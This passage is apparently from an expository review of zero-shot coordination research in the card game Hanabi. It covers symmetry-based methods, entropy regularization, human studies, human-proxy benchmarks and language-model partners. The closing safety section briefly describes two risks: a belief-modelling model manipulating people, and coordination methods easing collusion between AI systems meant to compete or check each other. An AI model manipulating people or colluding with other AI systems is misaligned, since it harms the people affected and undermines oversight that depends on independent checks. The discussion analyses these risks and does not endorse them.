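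These error estimates are probably too small. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that the usual calculation, which the NeurIPS paper also uses, treats every pairing as independent. Twelve agents make 132 ordered pairs, but each agent appears in 22 of them, so one unusually good or bad agent affects many results. Their correction uses each agent in only one pairing, which would leave six independent results from twelve agents.

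The SAD agents gained little and remained very poor partners. Muglich and colleagues note that if a policy acts very differently under each relabelling, averaging over many relabellings pushes it towards random play, which is equivariant but useless. They use this to explain why SAD agents lost slightly more games with $D_{10}$ (82.0%) than with $C_5$ (81.9%), but that difference is too small to need an explanation.

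"Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination" infers that other-play had not made its agents fully equivariant, because the symmetrizer improved them and should leave an equivariant network unchanged. The symmetrizer does leave such a network unchanged when each relabelled run keeps its own memory. When the memory is averaged, however, it also changes equivariant networks that remember colours, so the improvement doesn't show whether the agents were already equivariant.

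### What the proofs cover

The 2022 version of the paper contained two propositions that Muglich and colleagues presented as guarantees that the method could "prevent all symmetry breaking". The more useful one states that symmetrizing two relabelled copies of a policy gives the same policy. This is correct. Let $\pi'$ be the copy of $\pi$ that a permutation $\phi$ in $G$ produces, so that $\pi'(\phi a \mid \phi\tau) = \pi(a \mid \tau)$. Then

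$$S(\pi')(a \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \pi(\phi^{-1}ga \mid \phi^{-1}g\tau) = S(\pi)(a \mid \tau),$$

because $\phi^{-1}g$ also runs through the whole group. If one team uses green for "play" and the other is an exact copy with yellow in that role, symmetrizing makes them identical, as long as $G$ contains the permutation that relates them.

Symmetrizing with a smaller group often doesn't make all the recoloured copies of a policy identical. The 120 copies can still give 24 different policies after symmetrizing with $C_5$ and 12 with $D_{10}$. Two copies picked at random are then sure to become identical only one time in 24 with $C_5$ and one time in 12 with $D_{10}$.

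Using all 120 permutations would solve that problem, but policies that are not copies of each other could still clash. The symmetrizer does not change any rule that treats all colours alike, such as the other-play agent's use of any colour hint to get the fifth card played. That agent would still clash with a team that uses any colour hint to get the first card played.

In April 2024, Muglich and colleagues posted a version that drops both propositions and softens the abstract. In the broader impact statement, they changed the claim that equivariant networks "effectively solve symmetry breaking" to "effectively facilitate coordination". An erratum removes an incorrect inverse from the definition of a relabelled policy but does not mention the related error in the formula for equivariant policies. Neither error affects the experiments, because the symmetrizer's formula places the inverse correctly.

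### Symmetries of good play

Later work without Whiteson addresses clashes that relabelling the game cannot explain. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal with a light, or take a penalty of 5 to let Bob see the animal. A correct guess earns 10 for a cat and 11 for a dog, and a wrong one loses 10. "On means dog" and "on means cat" work equally well, but if Alice uses one code and Bob the other, every guess is wrong. Because the rewards for cats and dogs differ, the game's only symmetry is the one that changes nothing, so other-play is the same as self-play.

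Their solution is a wider class of relabellings, called expected return symmetries, which turn every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one even if they don't preserve the rules of the game. Swapping "on" and "off" turns one code into the other, so other-play with this swap teaches Alice to show Bob the animal. That scores 5.5 on average, about half as much as a shared code, but it works with strangers. The swap fits the formal definition only approximately, because turning the light on adds 0.01 to the reward. Muglich and colleagues later replaced the example with one that fits exactly.

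Agents can learn these relabellings from experience. In Hanabi, each agent first trains six self-play policies. It then swaps two actions and trains a network to alter the observations so that the policies still score well. After trying 64 swaps, it uses the eleven best relabellings for other-play. Muglich and colleagues report a cross-play score of 21.64 with this method, compared with 8.61 for other-play with all 120 colour permutations and 4.02 for plain self-play. They used a different learning algorithm from the 2022 experiments, so these scores can be compared only with each other. In the same set-up, symmetrizing the self-play agents over colours after training raised their median cross-play score only from 0.12 to 0.14.

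Improving compatibility can greatly reduce self-play performance. In Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, the method raised cross-play from 6.74 to 15.8 but cut self-play from 162.33 to 27.81. The method also can't resolve some clashes. Suppose two players choose between two levers twice and have matched the first time. They can both repeat their choice or both switch, and no relabelling of actions and observations turns one rule into the other.

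### Equivariance from more random training

Forkel and colleagues train equivariant policies without a list of symmetries or a special network. Many training methods encourage exploration by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Forkel and colleagues prove that if this bonus is large enough, training reaches the same policy from any starting point. That policy must be equivariant, because a relabelled copy of it would be an equally valid end point, and there is only one. The policy may be quite random, so after training the agent always takes the most probable action.

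The proof covers idealized training, with a separate set of numbers for every possible history and exact, continuous updates. An earlier version also covered training in noisy steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part and now present that result as a conjecture.

In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with a standard algorithm and an entropy weight of 0.01 scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. Raising the weight to 0.05 barely changed the self-play score, at 24.48, but raised cross-play to 24.45, above the previous record of 24.30. With three players, cross-play rose from 3.57 to 24.28. Because separate runs arrive at nearly the same policy, they also agree on conventions unrelated to colour, which equivariance alone cannot ensure.

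The method fails when good cooperation requires reliable play. In another version of the cat-and-dog game, the pair loses 8 points if Alice shows Bob the animal and earns 1 if she ends the game at once. Under the best equivariant policy, Alice shows the animal and the pair scores a total of 2. But when the bonus is large enough to make the agents compatible, Bob guesses too randomly for showing the animal to be worth the loss of 8 points, so Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, Forkel and colleagues found that the agents became compatible only when the bonus was so large that they could hardly learn to play.

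The method would also fail in the ten-lever game. A large bonus keeps both players pulling all ten levers almost equally often, so the 1-point levers look slightly better than the 0.9-point lever. When the players then choose their most probable action, they face a nine-way tie and match one time in nine.

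## What the methods show about cooperation with people

Both 2022 papers tested agents only with other agents. The conclusion that the methods would also help agents work with people depends on three further assumptions: that people avoid arbitrary codes, that agents with high cross-play scores also do well with people, and that the person and the agent share a goal. Experiments in Hanabi can test the first two assumptions but not the third, because the rules give every player the same score.

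### The conventions people use

Serious Hanabi players deliberately learn and use codes. On hanab.live, a public website for the game, the H-Group community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. In their October 2026 comparison of human players with OBL agents, Fukushima and Puphal link the indirect hints described earlier to one of these conventions, the finesse. In a finesse, a player responds to a hint about one card by playing another, whose position in the hand the community has agreed on in advance. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which a player received a colour hint about one card and immediately played another that no hint had pointed to. Going by the rules alone, these plays had a 69.6% chance of failing, but only 5.7% failed.

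Humans made 2.64% of their plays straight after a colour hint about a different card, compared with 0.28% for agents from the fifth round of off-belief learning. An agent that hasn't learned the finesse would take such a hint literally, like the mismatched green and yellow teams. Building colour symmetry into the network wouldn't help, because the finesse works the same way for every colour. A belief model could learn to interpret the finesse, but only if some of its training partners used it or something similar.

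In more common situations, people and OBL agents behave alike. When they play a card immediately after a colour hint points to it, the failure rate is lower than the rules alone predict, by 40.9 percentage points for humans and 40.3 for the fifth-round agents. The agents learned without human data that a colour hint marks a playable card, so at least one important human convention is not arbitrary. Fukushima and Puphal caution that their human games come from a community that teaches conventions, so casual players may differ.

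People also seem to look for hidden meaning when their partner is a machine. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 15,472 plays by people teamed with one of three rule-based agents, chosen at random for each game. Two of the agents, Full and Intentional, choose each hint for the action it should prompt from the person. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without this reasoning. People took similar risks with all three agents, playing cards that had a 38–41% chance of failing on the literal evidence. The actual failure rate was 34.4% with Outer, but as low as 14.4% with the agents that reason about intent. Two of the 228 participants made 53% of the plays, but Outer also did worse when the researchers compared each person's own games. People probably read intentions into Outer's hints that were not there, so an agent that avoids conventions can still mislead a person who expects them.

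### Do cross-play scores predict results with people?

The usual cross-play test pairs agents that differ only in their random seed. Independent designers would also write different code, so the test might make agents look more compatible than they are. In August 2026, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues examined this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using other-play agents for the card game Yokai. They varied details that programmers might choose differently, such as the type of network, the number of layers and the way the learning rate changes during training. They trained eight agents with each of the 22 resulting versions of the method.

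They discarded eleven versions that scored below 5 in self-play. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together (95% confidence interval 4.61–5.17), and agents from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75–4.94). Differences in code did not measurably lower scores. This supports the way both 2022 papers tested their agents, although it covers one method in one game, and a single team produced all the versions.

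Changing the training method matters much more. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, found that fourth-round OBL agents scored 23.9 with OBL agents from other runs, but 13.5 with a mixed pool of other agents. A version of other-play that also trains agents to predict whether their cards are playable scored 23.0 and 16.4. Part of the drop is due to weak partners, since the pool included a bot that moves at random. But the ranking also changed, with OBL ahead in the first test and other-play ahead in the second.

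Results with people were already mixed before 2022. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collected earlier scores for SAD and other-play agents, both with the extra prediction task. SAD scored 21.1 in cross-play and 9.2 with people, while other-play scored 22.5 and 15.8. Other-play was ahead in both settings, but by only 1.4 points in cross-play, compared with 6.6 with people. The human scores came from a small experiment with only two shuffles of the deck.

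Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 29 people played three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules. The participants did not know which was which. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though a sample this small could miss a moderate difference. But participants clearly preferred SmartBot and said they trusted and understood it more. Experienced players were especially negative about the other-play agent. One scored 70 points over three games with it and 35 with SmartBot, yet strongly preferred SmartBot.

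Scores also rose between the first three games and the last three, probably because people were learning. Cross-play between fixed policies can't measure this kind of learning. Siu and colleagues add that other-play assumes a partner who has also prepared to play with strangers, whereas human players often agree on conventions beforehand and discuss their games afterwards.

The 2025 experiment had 241 participants and eight agents. Each person played four games with each of two agents and rated each agent's teamwork on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 35. With the random bot excluded, the ratings correlated at 0.23 with an agent's cross-play score within its own training method, and at 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, with its score in the mixed pool. Even the scores people achieved with an agent correlated at only 0.20 with their ratings.

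OBL agents received some of the highest ratings, while other-play agents were rated poorly despite having the best scores in the mixed pool. Obvious mistakes may have contributed to the low ratings. In 43% of the cases where participants marked an agent's play of a card as questionable, the information the agent already had showed that the card was unplayable.

These correlations are uncertain even with 241 participants, because each agent has only one cross-play score of each kind. The comparison therefore covers seven agents, or five for cross-play within a method. It also concerns how much people liked an agent, which the 2021 study had shown can differ from how well they scored with it. Still, these results give no reason to expect that a gain of about one point in cross-play, such as the symmetrizer gave other-play agents, would carry over to people.

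### Testing with imitation humans

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, including Muglich and Foerster, built artificial players that imitate people (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). The team first trained networks to copy human moves, using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. Copying alone works badly in situations that the human games don't cover, and in two-player self-play these clones scored zero in 11–18% of games.

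The team then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human behaviour. Training minimized

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}}),$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the new player's action probabilities have moved from the clone's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The resulting human proxies scored zero in at most 0.1% of two-player games. They predicted a person's next move correctly 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points less often than the clones, so the extra reliability cost some human likeness.

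Researchers who enter the challenge receive a sample of 1,858 two-player human games for training. The proxies stay on a server so that agents cannot train with them. The table shows the two-player results.

| Agent | Human games used | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OBL, fourth round | None | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a human clone | Sample | 19.41 | 20 |
| Best response to a pool of self-play agents | None | 14.01 | 16 |
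| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 19 |
| Clone improved by self-play | Sample | 12.76 | 15 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with conventions explained | None | 9.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, basic prompt | None | 5.43 | 0 |
| Human clone | Sample | 2.12 | 0 |
| *For reference:* best response to a clone trained on all the games | All | 22.59 | 23 |
| *For reference:* proxies in self-play | All | 22.76 | 23 |

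The table includes a method similar to each of the 2022 methods, but not the methods themselves. The best response to a pool of self-play agents resembles the ICML paper's best response without the belief model, and other-play has the same aim as the equivariant networks. These two similar methods each averaged about 14 points. Other-play's median of 19 is far above its average, which suggests that it often cooperated well but also lost many games outright. This fits the finding that human conventions go beyond colour codes.

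OBL came within two points of the proxies' own score without seeing any human games. The best response to a clone scored 19.41 with the sample of human games and 22.59 with all of them. Comparing it with OBL favours the human-data method, though, because the same games shaped the proxies. One experiment these results suggest for the ICML method is to train its belief model on human games and give the model's hidden state to a best response.

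DeepSeek-R1, a language model without special training for Hanabi, played 100 games with each prompt, while the other agents played 1,000. It scored zero in at least half of its two-player games, even with the H-Group conventions explained, but it averaged 14.62 with three players and beat every other agent in that test. OBL was not included in the three-player test because no trained three-player version was available.

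Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet compared the proxies with live human partners. The proxies match people on simple measures, such as how often they give hints, but may miss rarer conventions. When Fukushima and Puphal trained their own clones on human games, the clones reproduced the conventions that people share with OBL agents but not those specific to humans. If the challenge's proxies have the same weakness, its scores overstate how well agents that do not know the finesse would play with people.

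### Language models as partners

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five, using three kinds of prompt. The first described only the current state of the game. The second added strategic advice, a list of what each card could still be, and an instruction to work out probabilities. In the third, models had to keep their own notes from turn to turn. The best models averaged about 15–18 points, compared with about 18–23 for experienced human players.

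Ramesh and colleagues tested cross-play with the note-keeping prompt and two models of different strength. Averaged over all team sizes, teams of only Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9 and teams of only o4-mini scored 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between. Even when the stronger model took only a fifth of the turns, it raised the score by about 1.7 points. Traditional reinforcement-learning agents behave very differently. For example, two SAD agents that each excel in self-play usually fail when paired with each other.

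Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it comes from one pair of models. Their study also let teams keep their points after losing all their fuses, whereas the 2022 papers gave such teams zero. The collapse of SAD pairs would have looked less severe under the more lenient rule. The rule may also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in two-player self-play in that study but did so badly with the human proxies.

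If the result holds for other models, incompatible private codes are a smaller problem for language models than for the agents of 2022. Models that learned from human writing already share names for the colours and ideas about what a hint implies, while SAD agents develop their codes from scratch. The language models' weakness was keeping track of the game. The four strongest scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on average when they had to keep notes instead of receiving the list of possible cards. A belief model might help with this because it both decodes conventions and tracks hidden cards, but treating colours as interchangeable would not help.

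Ramesh and colleagues suggest training language models through self-play as a next step, which could bring back private codes. Rewarding a team only for its own score does not train it to remain understandable to outsiders. If private codes did return, both 2022 methods would become more relevant again.

### Safety and the assumption of a shared goal

In the ICML paper, Muglich and colleagues call interpretability "critical for building trustworthy and safe systems" and present their analysis of the belief model as a contribution to it. They did not test whether the analysis helps anyone predict an agent's moves or decide when to rely on it. The analysis also serves a researcher who studies the agent afterwards, while a teammate has to understand the agent during the game. The 2021 study by Siu and colleagues measured teammates' understanding by asking people whether they understood the agent's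 intentions. Experienced players rated other-play much lower than novices did, although its designers built it to cooperate with strangers.

The impact statement of the NeurIPS paper treats fully cooperative settings as benign. Ramesh and colleagues are more cautious about their own work. They warn that a model good at working out what others believe could also manipulate them, but stress that they study only cooperative settings.

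An agent trained with partners who share its reward may later meet one with a different goal. If a hint usually implies that a card is playable, a partner who wants the team to lose can give that hint mostly when the card is unplayable, while telling the truth about the card's colour or rank. The better an agent is at reading implied meanings, the more such a partner can harm its play, unless it trained with partners who mislead.

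*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, addresses a wider range of situations, including ones where interests only partly overlap. Besides understanding and communication, it covers how agents can make credible commitments and which institutions support cooperation. Neither 2022 method deals with commitments or institutions, and Hanabi players have little need of them because nobody gains by breaking an agreement. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that cooperation within a group can harm people outside it.

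*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Cross-play in Hanabi measures miscoordination, in which agents fail to work together despite having the same goal. Conflict arises from differing goals, and collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between AI systems that are supposed to compete or check one another. Methods that help unfamiliar agents cooperate could reduce miscoordination but could also make collusion easier.

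Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination with the example of road traffic, where drivers all want to avoid a crash but may compete to go first at a junction. Whiteson discussed machine learning for driverless cars on the podcast *Robot Talk* on 5 December 2025. Robohub's introduction to the episode listed his research interests as deep reinforcement learning and imitation learning, in which a system learns from examples of behaviour. Examples of human driving can include people who push in or refuse to give way, but training an agent only with partners that share its reward does not prepare it for them.
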